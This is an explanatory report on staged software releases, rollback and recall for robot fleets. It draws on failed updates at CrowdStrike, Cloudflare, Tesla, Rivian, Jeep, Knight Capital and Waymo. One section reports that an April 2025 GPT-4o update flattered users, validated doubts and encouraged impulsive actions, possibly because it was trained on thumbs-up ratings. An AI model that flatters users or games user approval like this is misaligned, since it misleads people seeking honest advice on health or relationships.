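Developers also need internal rules for deciding when a new version is ready. In 2025, the robotaxi operator Waymo published guidelines for approving releases of its driving software. Under the guidelines, reviewers judge whether a release is ready by assessing its remaining risk against a set of criteria, and people with the authority to approve or refuse it then decide whether it goes into service.

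This approach assesses each release separately, even though the same company produced the previous one by much the same process. It avoids the main weakness of *ICAN-Deploy*, because an earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over to new behaviour. The developer has more work to do, however, because it has to gather enough evidence for every release. Much of that evidence has to come from simulation and earlier driving, since a new release has had little or no time on the road.

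Waymo applies its own guidelines, so an outside authority could not rely on them without seeing the thresholds, the evidence for a particular release, and any cases in which reviewers refused a release. Regulators can also act after a release, including through recalls that the maker carries out with another software update. That update is also a new version, so the maker has to decide whether it is ready before sending it to the fleet.

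## Rollback, restriction and physical recovery

An operator who finds a fault in a new version can return to the old version (rollback), keep the new one but forbid some of its uses (restriction), or take the machines out of service.

A restriction is usually the fastest response, because it changes a limit that the robot already checks, and the robot doesn't have to restart. A robot can also stop almost at once, but it may have to put down its load and drive out of an aisle before it can safely be taken out of service. A rollback may take seconds if both versions of a skill are in memory, but much longer if the robot has to restart and check its calibration.

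The fastest response doesn't always do the least harm, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Fault in the new version | Response likely to do least harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking model drops glossy mailers | Send mailers to other stations, then roll back | The old model handled them well |
| Navigation gets stuck on ramps, but no longer hits shelves | Keep the new version and forbid ramps | Rollback would bring back the collisions |
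| Arm exceeds its force limit for unknown reasons | Take it out of service | The limit itself may have failed, so the old version may be unsafe too |

The ramp rule resembles Waymo's interim limits on freeway driving.

An operator can also combine these responses. In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a mobile robot still succeeds on 96% of its tasks after a camera firmware update, but its 99th-percentile control cycle time has risen from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. The paper recommends restricting the robot's motion or switching to a safety controller before anything goes wrong. The operator then freezes the rollout, saves the logs, and restores the last firmware, model and calibration that passed validation together.

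At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 12.8 centimetres in 128 milliseconds. Limiting the robot's speed to 0.78 metres per second would reduce that distance to the 10 centimetres that the deadline allows. This would make the robot safer during the rollback, but its control loop would still be too slow.

### Three forms of withdrawal

Qin and colleagues describe three ways to withdraw a version that misbehaves after activation:

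- Immediate removal, which they call hard rollback, puts the previous version back in control.
- Demotion to testing, or soft demotion, returns the new version to sandbox tests or shadow runs, where engineers can study the fault.
- Limitation to safer environments, or profile demotion, lets the new version keep working in a fenced cell, for example, but not near people.

With the first two, the robot has to stop unless it has an older version that is fit to take over. The third works only if the robot correctly recognises where it is. The paper's detailed rules include a transition from "active" to "rolled-back" but none from "active" to "demoted", so engineers who implement them would have to add one.

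### How two-slot updating works

If a robot cannot start after an update, it cannot download a repair, and someone has to fix it by hand, as technicians did with many computers after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Two-slot updating reduces this risk by keeping two complete copies of the software, called images, in separate parts of the robot's storage. A small program called the bootloader runs first and chooses which image to start.

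1. The robot writes the new image to the spare slot while the old image keeps running. If the power fails, the old image is still intact.
2. The bootloader checks the new image's signature.
3. The robot finishes its job, restarts, and runs the new image once as a trial. The old image remains the default.
4. The new image runs self-checks. For example, it confirms that the motors respond, the sensors send plausible readings and the emergency stop works.
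5. If the checks pass, the new image becomes the default. If they fail, the robot restarts with the old one.

Apache Mynewt, an operating system for small devices, marks a new image for trial with a "pending" flag. The second reboot restores the original image unless a command confirms the new one. MCUboot, an open-source bootloader, swaps the contents of the two slots before the trial, according to Trusted Firmware's *Boot Loader*. Trusted Firmware's *tfm secure boot* adds that the swap can survive a power cut.

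If the new image freezes, it may never trigger the second reboot, so the robot also needs a watchdog timer, which restarts the processor when the software stops responding.

Self-checks mostly catch software that doesn't start or can't reach its hardware. A picking model that drops mailers could pass every check, so the operator should keep the old image until the staged rollout is over. With weekly releases, the next download would normally overwrite that image. If engineers then found a fault that began two releases ago, both image slots would hold faulty versions.

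### Motor and safety firmware

Robots often have separate small processors, called microcontrollers, for their motors and safety functions. In *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, a developer with a small fleet says that updates to the main computer arrive over the network and are easy to reverse. But changing the microcontroller firmware requires someone to plug in a cable, which is annoying with three robots and takes a full day with 30.

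The developer's update tool, Mender, works well for the main computer but doesn't update the microcontrollers. Keeping two firmware slots would also fill the whole chip, with half for each image. Another participant's team already uses two slots. It shuts down the robot's main software, starts the new firmware directly, and makes that firmware the default only after testing it. A third participant also recommends taking the robot out of service, because replacing motor and safety firmware while other software is running can cause the most frightening failures. These accounts come from a few developers, and the third participant had not yet used the two-slot method in production.

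The main computer and the motor firmware also have to work together, so several participants recommend releasing them as one tested pair. It is safer to test both new images together before confirming either. One participant instead suggests updating the microcontroller after the main computer has committed to its new software, but if the firmware update then fails, the robot has new software on the computer and old firmware on the motors. The power could also fail between the two confirmations, so the robot should check the pair at every start and not move if the versions don't match.

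### What a rollback leaves behind

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes digital rollback from physical compensation. A computer can restore a database to an earlier state, but after a collision or a mistaken shipment, people can only repair the damage or send the goods back.

Even the data may be hard to restore. Suppose a navigation update on Monday converts the warehouse map to a format that the old version cannot read. On Wednesday, staff mark a damaged floor as a no-go zone, and on Thursday the operator rolls back the update. Restoring a snapshot of the map taken before the update would remove the zone and send robots across the damaged floor. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests either a snapshot or a reversible migration for such data. A reversible migration is better here because it can convert the current map, including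 the no-go zone, back to the old format.

The robot's body may also have changed since the update. If a technician moved the camera and recalibrated it for the new version, the old calibration file is now wrong. If the new version gripped 40% harder for a month, it may have worn the gripper pads so much that the old version's gentler grip slips. Gao and colleagues warn that rollback may not restore earlier behaviour after physical changes, and that a restarted robot may keep outdated memory.

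People also adapt to new behaviour. Suppose an update makes a robot arm pause whenever someone reaches into its work area, and workers start reaching in to straighten boxes. After a rollback, the arm no longer pauses, but the workers may still reach in. The operator should tell them about the change before the arm restarts, and may need to add a barrier for the first few shifts.

### Recovering the vials

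In the laboratory example from the Shanghai monograph, an update makes caps slip more often. After the operator stops the rollout, each affected robot keeps supporting its vial and, if it can, moves to a stopping position that engineers have validated. Staff hold any samples they are unsure about for inspection and save the logs.

The monograph treats restoring the software and recovering the samples as separate duties, since restoring the software does not recover a spilled sample. To restore the software, the operator reinstalls the last validated configuration, checks the calibration, and has the robot pass a physical acceptance run before it returns to work. If the firmware cannot be rolled back, the operator needs a tested recovery image or a maintenance procedure.

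To recover a sample, the robot must first find out what happened to it. It may need to look at the vial from another angle, touch the cap gently or weigh the vial. If the cap is half off, moving the arm back to its earlier pose doesn't screw it back on. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish between reaching a safe state, making the task possible again and resuming it. A robot holding a half-open vial steadily may be safe but still unable to continue.

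If the new version adds 5 millilitres of a reagent and the rollback interrupts it before it records the step, the old version could add another 5 millilitres. To prevent this, the monograph recommends checkpoints that record the sample's identity, measured quantity and completed steps outside the policy's memory. The robot must still compare the checkpoint with the vial, because someone may have moved the vial or the sample may have sat too long to be usable.

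Restoring an earlier software version cannot remove a wrong reagent that the robot has already added. The robot should therefore verify the sample and the reagent before adding the reagent.

### Security rules that forbid old versions

An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a defence called a security counter. The maker raises this number whenever a release fixes a security flaw. Once a device has installed that release, it accepts an image only if:

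image's security counter ≥ device's stored counter

The counter is separate from the version number, so some downgrades remain possible. In this example, a robot can return from version 6.1 to 6.0, but not from 7.0 to either.

| Motor firmware | Change | Security counter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Original release | 3 |
| 6.1 | Smoother braking | 3 |
| 7.0 | Security fix and new motor timing | 4 |

If the new timing makes the wheels jerk, the operator needs another way to restore the old timing. The best preparation is for the maker to build and test a version 6.2, with the old timing, the security fix and a counter of 4, before releasing 7.0. This adds work to every security release. Without version 6.2, the operator can only restrict the robots or take them out of service until the maker supplies a repair.

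The bootloader should also wait until the new image passes its trial before raising the stored counter. If it raises the counter first and the trial fails, it will refuse the old image and leave the robot with no working version. An attacker can still reinstall the flawed old version during the trial, so the trial should be short.

Trusted Firmware-M allows a separate counter for each image, so a fix to the network software need not block an older picking model. But if the main computer and motor firmware work only as a tested pair, blocking the old version of one makes the old version of the other unusable. MCUboot's image format has a field that lists an image's dependence on another, which can help the operator detect this problem before release.

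### How often rollback worked in simulation

In experiment E4, Qin and colleagues activated upgraded skills on a simulated robot and then disturbed its operation. They made 60 rollback attempts for each kind of disturbance, spread over five random seeds. The success counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Disturbance | Successful rollbacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 47 of 60 | 78.3% |
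| Changed distribution of objects | 48 of 60 | 80.0% |
| Delayed motors | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |
| All three together | 47 of 60 | 78.3% |
| Total | 191 of 240 | 79.6% |

The total in the paper's abstract is 79.8%, but no whole number of successes out of 240 produces that figure. According to the text, the combined disturbance was the most difficult and had the highest variance, but in the results it tied with sensor noise and had the lowest standard deviation of the four. Differences of one or two rollbacks in 60 are too small to show that any disturbance was harder than another.

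The other 49 attempts failed, and the paper doesn't report whether the robot stopped, stayed on the new version or continued unsafely. An appendix lists general reasons a rollback can fail, including corrupted data, mismatched dependencies and a late trigger, but doesn't count how often each occurred. The paper gives no figure for recovery time, although it was one of the experiment's planned outcomes and the software records the time to each rollback. It reports only that task success partially recovered and that unsafe continuation stayed low.

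A physical robot may well do worse than the success rate, which covers only rollbacks that the system triggered and leaves out faults that the monitoring missed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator restores an earlier state instantly. A real arm has to move to a safe position and may be touching something.

They also estimate that rollback success would fall to 58.3% without the recovery check before activation. This is hard to reconcile with the screening experiment, in which that check blocked no versions.

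### A rollback drill

Before a release, an operator could run the following drill in a closed test area, with robots of every hardware revision and some deliberately faulty builds. The time limits and tolerances are invented.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Cut the power while the robot writes the new image, and again during the trial boot | The robot starts a complete, matching set of software without a cable |
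| Offer an image with the wrong signature and one with too low a security counter | The robot refuses both and keeps its working version |
| Install a build that freezes after starting | The old version returns within five minutes without help |
| Send a speed restriction while one robot is offline | Connected robots obey within 10 seconds; the offline robot slows down when its permission expires |
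| Roll back while the robot is holding a half-open vial of water | The robot spills nothing, repeats no completed step and marks the vial for inspection |
| Change the map under the new version, then roll back | The old version can read the map, and every new no-go zone is still there |
| Return the robot to work | Calibration is within tolerance, and the robot passes 20 standard tasks without exceeding a force limit |

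The signature test has a precedent in MCUboot's published test plan, which includes images signed with the wrong key. Someone from an ordinary shift should run the drill from the written instructions, because the engineer who designed the rollback may be unavailable when a real one is needed.

The operator should measure recovery time as the Shanghai monograph defines it, from detection of the fault to verified return to service, including any wait for help. If nine robots recover in five minutes and a tenth is still waiting for a technician two days later, the operator should report the tenth as unresolved, because an average over the other nine would leave out the most serious failure.

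One successful run is weak evidence that a rollback is reliable. According to the monograph, 20 successes in 20 attempts leave a 95% upper confidence limit of about 14% on the failure rate. The operator would need 59 successes without a failure to bring the limit below 5%. But 20 attempts are enough to detect a rollback as unreliable as the one in E4, which would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all.

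If the robots fail the map test and nobody can make the migration reversible, the operator can still release the update but should treat it as a one-way change. The update needs a longer first stage, a snapshot of the old map, and a separate list of any safety changes made later, so that staff can re-enter them by hand.

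## What failed releases to computers, cars and AI services show

The best-documented failed updates went to office computers, websites, cars and a chatbot rather than to robots. Several of the companies published post-mortems, and US law requires car makers to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. Readers can use these records to work out how each fault spread, who noticed it and how long the company took to stop it.

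### Data files that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that companies run on their computers to detect attacks. New versions go to CrowdStrike's own machines first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these precautions covered only the program. The company also sent out small data files that define suspicious patterns, and it released those without stages so it could respond quickly to new attacks.

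On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines.

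The fault had been in the program since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first four releases all used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require a specific value there. The program read past the end of its list, and because part of it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. An automatic checker had approved the file because it was written to expect 21 values. CrowdStrike had also relied partly on the success of the four earlier releases, which provided no evidence about the 21st field.

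A small first stage would very probably have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. A thousand computers running the file for ten minutes should have been enough. However, a crashed computer can't report an error, so the gate would have had to count machines that stopped reporting. A gate for robot updates would have to do the same.

Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that many kept restarting, and that staff had to apply the workaround to each one by hand unless they could automate it. Ten days later, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level. A two-slot design that covered data files as well as programs might have restored the old file automatically.

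CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and collects measurements before each wider release. Customers can also choose when and where to receive the files. The company corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and now tests every field with specific values.

#### Cloudflare's first outage

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also treated programs and data differently. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company released new software to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and automatically restored the old version if something went wrong. But configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds.

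The first outage involved a machine-learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model uses a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that the estimate is based on. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and servers across the network loaded it. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces the fault to a change in the database's permissions that made the query return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the servers had room for 200. When servers loaded a file with more than 200, the software that handles web requests failed.

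The engineers were changing the database one part at a time, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part they had already changed and a good file otherwise, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered. The team suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in the official timeline. Cloudflare's team didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. In its December plan, Cloudflare wrote that the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with this timeline.

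The database change was rolled out in stages, but the file it produced was not. A robot operator could make the same mistake by updating its map servers one at a time while each server sends maps to the whole fleet. To contain a bad map, the operator would have to release new maps to one warehouse first, whichever server made them.

The same file also affected two versions of Cloudflare's software differently. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real visitors. Anyone who watched only the error rate would have missed the fault in the older version.

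#### A faulty emergency switch

The second outage came 17 days later. *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes how engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they switched it off through the system that reaches every server in seconds.

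The change triggered a years-old bug in Cloudflare's older request-handling software. For 25 minutes, the bug affected customers that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The newer software, which had failed outright in November, handled the change correctly. Testing on only one version would have been misleading both times, so the first cohort should include every version still in use.

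The engineers had used an established emergency procedure, a kill switch that had helped to end earlier incidents, but they had never used it on this kind of rule. An emergency restriction on a robot fleet, such as an order that forbids ramps, carries a similar risk because it also changes every robot at once. The operator should therefore rehearse each type of restriction before an emergency.

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to release configuration changes gradually, but it had not finished the work by December. On 1 May 2026, it announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it step by step and reverses it automatically if the network's health declines. A server that can't read a new feature file keeps the old one. If it has no old file, it lets traffic through without a bot score.

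Keeping the last good file is a sensible default for robots too, as long as the file isn't out of date, but running without one is often a bad default. A website can let some bot traffic through for an hour, but a robot that has lost the data it needs to detect people should not keep moving among them.

Cloudflare estimates that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. It also says that configuration changes go out gradually "in most cases", so some may still reach the whole network at once.

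### Updates that reached only some cars

On 23 October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, to owners in an early-access programme. When a car woke from a standby mode, two chips in its computer could lose contact, making the neural networks that process video run irregularly. The car could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake for no reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which gives Tesla's account of the fault, lists 11,728 affected cars.

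Customers began reporting false braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it turned off emergency braking and collision warnings, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening and began sending out a fix on Monday morning. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might have been related and knew of no crashes or injuries. Every affected car had the fix by 12 November.

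The early-access group limited the number of cars at risk, as a first cohort would, but a smaller group might have been enough. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. If each car had the same independent chance of producing a report, the chance of at least one report would have been 28% with 100 cars and 96% with 1,000. These figures are rough, since some owners may have said nothing and a single complaint is easy to dismiss, but they suggest that a cohort of about 1,000 could have revealed the fault almost as quickly, with less than a tenth of the cars exposed.

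Tesla's internal tests had caught a different regression. According to Carscoops, chief executive Elon Musk said the release was a day late because some left turns at traffic lights had become worse. Digital Trends' *Tesla pulls latest Full Self-Driving beta less than a day after release* reports that, after the withdrawal, he argued that internal tests can't cover all hardware in all conditions. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the first public group had to be so large. The main danger was a collision from behind, so drivers who had not joined the programme were also at risk.

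Turning off emergency braking also left those cars without its protection in real emergencies until the repair arrived. It was probably still the better choice for a day or two.

#### Rivian's wrong file

Rivian, an electric-vehicle maker, tested its November 2023 update for more than a month on at least 1,000 vehicles. Then someone selected the wrong link and sent customers a different build with the wrong security certificate. The installation failed partway, and most functions on the cars' screens stopped working. Software chief Wassym Bensaid told Electrek that the problem affected about 3% of the company's consumer vehicles.

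In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024), Rivian says drivers may have been unable to control the defroster, which could have made it harder to see the road. The company identified the problem and cancelled the update within two hours of release, but 1,463 vehicles had already installed it. Rivian knew of no crashes. It released a repair two days later, and all the vehicles had it by 19 November. Rivian could deliver the repair remotely because other systems in the cars were still working.

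The month of testing didn't help because it was done on a different file. Electrek's account suggests that the faulty build was briefly tried on at least two developers' vehicles, where the wrong certificate caused no problem. A trial on some ordinary customer vehicles would have revealed the fault immediately, and Rivian said it would try future updates on such vehicles first. An operator could also have each robot report the fingerprint of the file it received, and halt the rollout if it doesn't match the tested file's.

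Neither Rivian's filing nor Bensaid's account mentions planned stages. Few vehicles were affected, probably because owners start the installation themselves and most had not done so within two hours. Robots that install updates automatically overnight would not have this protection.

### Jeeps that lost power on the road

On Friday 10 October 2025, some owners of plug-in hybrid Jeeps received an update to the Uconnect infotainment system. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes cars that suddenly lost power while being driven and others that had to be towed.

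The update changed the telematics module, which connects the car to outside networks. The module could then fail to communicate properly with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, which could make the processor restart. If this happened on the road, the engine and motor stopped driving the wheels without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed by Jeep's maker FCA US, covers 24,238 Wranglers that may have received the update.

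The filing doesn't indicate whether FCA US released the update in stages, and the other published accounts are inconclusive. If it did, the stages were too large or too short to keep the fault from reaching twice as many cars as in Tesla's case.

Drivers noticed the problem first. On Saturday, a Jeep representative warned them on a forum to be extremely careful if they had installed the update, and to keep postponing it if they had not. The representative later wrote that Jeep had cancelled the update the same day, according to The Stack. But the company's safety office did not open an investigation until Tuesday 14 October. NHTSA called that day to report more than 200 complaints, and Canada's regulator had seven more.

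By then FCA US had also collected 111 customer-assistance records and 69 field reports that might have been related, the earliest from the day of the release. It knew of no accidents or injuries. By 17 October, it had changed a setting on its own servers to prevent further losses of power but was still working on a permanent repair.

The support staff seem to have known about the danger days before the safety office acted. A gate that counts customer complaints is useful only if the complaints quickly reach someone who can stop the rollout and tell people which machines not to use. Monitoring also has to continue while the machine is in use. A test that ended when a parked Jeep restarted normally could easily have missed a fault that appeared on the road.

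### Knight Capital's forgotten server

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from an incomplete software release, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. To prepare for a new kind of stock order, the firm copied new code to its eight order-routing servers a few at a time over several days in late July. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using years earlier but had left on the servers. When the market opened on 1 August and orders with the flag arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending out orders because it could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more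 than $460 million.

Installing the code in stages over several days gave Knight no protection, because the firm in effect activated it everywhere at once on 1 August, when the servers first received the new kind of order.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run the old function too. The old software was safe only with the old orders, so before a rollback an operator has to check what the other machines are sending as well as which version each machine runs.

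Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function, but nobody had set them up as alerts or acted on them. Comparing the installed version on all eight servers would have revealed the mistake in minutes, as would a rule that trading cannot start until every server reports the same version. Without such a rule, even a careful staged rollout can leave one machine on the old version.

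### Favourable tests of a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users soon complained that the model praised them excessively, even for bad ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A fault that lasts four or five days can do more harm in a chatbot than in ordinary software, because some people ask chatbots for advice about their health or relationships.

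OpenAI had first tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Its other standard tests also looked good, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and gave more weight to the favourable results.

People often enjoy praise, so a test of whether users like a model can favor flattery, the fault it should detect. The training may have made this worse, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model could then score better on both the ratings and the user test while giving worse advice.

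A larger or longer first stage would not have solved this problem, because more users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model without showing whether it flattered them. OpenAI later decided to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. The second change matters more, because no list of tests will include every fault and an experienced tester may notice one that the tests miss.

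### What the cases jointly support

The table compares how quickly four of the companies stopped sending a bad update and how long the repairs took.

| Update | Machines affected | From release to halt | Progress of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million | 78 minutes | About 99% back online after 10 days |
| Tesla, 2021 | 11,728 | Less than a day | All repaired within 20 days |
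| Rivian, 2023 | 1,463 | Within 2 hours | All repaired within 6 days |
| Jeep, 2025 | Up to 24,238 | Same day, according to Jeep support | Interim fix within 7 days |

CrowdStrike stopped its update faster than any of the car makers but had by far the most machines to repair. A fast halt gives little protection if the update has already reached everyone. At CrowdStrike's average rate of more than 100,000 machines a minute, halting the release after ten minutes instead of 78 would still have left about a million crashed computers.

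Several companies also misjudged which changes needed care. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare staged their program updates well but did not stage their data updates. Cloudflare's engineers thought that switching off a testing tool could not affect customers. The Rivian and Jeep updates were to screens and communications, yet one could reduce visibility and the other could stop the car on the road. Sanghi's advice to use a shorter canary for low-risk updates is therefore safe only if the operator judges risk by the worst thing a failed update could do to the machine, rather than by the type of file. For a robot fleet, maps, calibration files, speed limits and emergency restrictions belong in the staged rollout, although an urgent change may have to move through the stages in minutes.

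A small first stage would very likely have caught the CrowdStrike file and Rivian's wrong build. It would very likely also have caught Cloudflare's two faults if it had included the affected software. Tesla would have needed a larger group to catch its fault. Knight Capital needed instead to check every server, and OpenAI needed a better measure of GPT-4o's behaviour.

#### The failures nobody hears about

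These cases cannot show how often staged rollouts work. When a company stops a bad update after 20 machines, it rarely publishes a post-mortem. The public knows about Tesla's bad left turns only because Musk mentioned them. Updates that go to everyone at once and cause no trouble leave no public record either.

Counting publicly known failures can hide the benefit of staging. Suppose companies A and B each release 1,000 updates, ten of them faulty. Company A stages its updates and stops nine of the ten faults early, while company B releases everything at once and stops none. The public hears about one failure at A and ten at B. If ten companies work like A and only one like B, the public hears about ten failures with staging and ten without. People may then conclude that staging makes no difference, although it stopped 90% of the faults at the companies that used it.

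The record can also make unstaged releases look more dangerous than they are. At company B, 99% of updates did no harm, but only the ten that did harm made the news. Companies also have their own reasons to recommend staging in a post-mortem, because a promise to release more gradually is easy to explain and hard for outsiders to check.

This problem affects the car filings less because a carmaker must report safety defects even if it doesn't want publicity. The filings still leave out faults that cause only inconvenience. If Rivian's update had disabled the music but not the defroster, there might have been no recall report. Likewise, a warehouse whose robot arms drop more packages after an update may restore the old version and tell nobody, which could be one reason why robots are missing from the well-known cases.

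To measure how well staging works, researchers would need to know how many updates a company released, how many it stopped at each stage, and how many faults it found only after full release. Cloudflare has published a small part of this data. In one week in April 2026, it started more than 50 deployments of a single service, the system that runs customers' code on its network, but it did not report how many the health checks stopped.

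## What robotaxi recalls show

Robotaxis are the closest thing to a large robot fleet with a public record of its faults. Waymo owns thousands of driverless cars, can change the software on all of them, and has to file the same NHTSA defect reports as a car maker. Three of its 2026 recalls involved flooded roads and closed freeway lanes, conditions a car may go weeks without encountering.

### What a recall means for a robotaxi

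When an ordinary car has a safety defect, the manufacturer usually writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its cars and can send them the repair over the network. A recall doesn't mean that the cars leave the road, as Dent (2026) explains in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

The date of a recall also does not reliably show when the cars had the fault. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software released before 7 November 2024. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. Every affected car already had the new software by the time Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In other cases, Waymo has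 announced a recall before it had a repair.

A recall also doesn't show that a recent update caused the fault. An update clearly caused the Jeep failures of 2025, but Waymo's filings on flooded roads and freeway construction zones leave the cause field blank. These filings cover systems produced since March 2022 and don't identify a release that introduced the fault. It could have been in the software for years before a car encountered the conditions that exposed it, or it could have arrived with an update.

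### Three recalls in 2026

The dates for the first two recalls below come from Waymo's own accounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The dates for the third come from press reports, mainly Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

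| | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| First event listed | 20 April | 11 April | Between 1 October and 6 November |
| Interim limits | 20 April: no driving at times and places with a raised flood risk | Freeway limits after meetings that began on 20 April, and again after a meeting on 19 May | 6 November: software change; 11 November: California ban; then no freeways anywhere |
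| Recall | Decided 24 April | Decided 8 June | Filed 19 November |
| Final fix | Still in development in May | Sent to cars 16–29 June | Still in development in late November |

In the flood case, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but it didn't stop. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep every car away from similar roads when flooding was likely.

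The first freeway events were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June fix was meant to correct both problems and make a car slow down if it might already be in a construction zone.

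Press accounts disagree about when Waymo first restricted freeway driving. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) mentions only the restriction in May, and several later reports call November's halt the second. The filing shows that Waymo had already imposed two restrictions by then, so November's was at least the third of the year. Waymo imposed the first after the Phoenix events, during a series of meetings that began on 20 April, and kept it until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. It imposed the second after the Bay Area events. The filing doesn't give the exact day of the first restriction or the cities it covered.

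Sources disagree on when Waymo returned to freeways. Waymo's filing gives 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July in Phoenix. Both could be right if the first trips in June were tests or employee rides, but no published account confirms that they were.

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off section on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. Its reasons included three cars that entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another that tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter,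 2026) dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, so it is unclear whether they are the three that Waymo dates to 9 November.

### Why a small first cohort could miss these faults

In both spring filings, Waymo estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the fault, so any car could have revealed it, but only under the right conditions. Fifty cars could have driven around sunny Los Angeles for weeks without encountering a flooded road.

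The filing lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones over 38 days. If each entry was equally likely to involve any of the 3,871 cars, and only 50 of them had been running the faulty software, the chance of at least one entry during that period would have been roughly 16%. With 500 cars, it would have been roughly 83%.

The cohort's location would have mattered as much as its size. All 13 entries happened on three dates in two metropolitan areas, so a cohort in Phoenix might have encountered several of those closures in one day, while a cohort in Miami would have encountered none.

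Because the cars shared a fault, several could also fail at the same closure before anyone intervened. An earlier recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. After one car fails somewhere, the operator should keep the others away from that place while engineers investigate.

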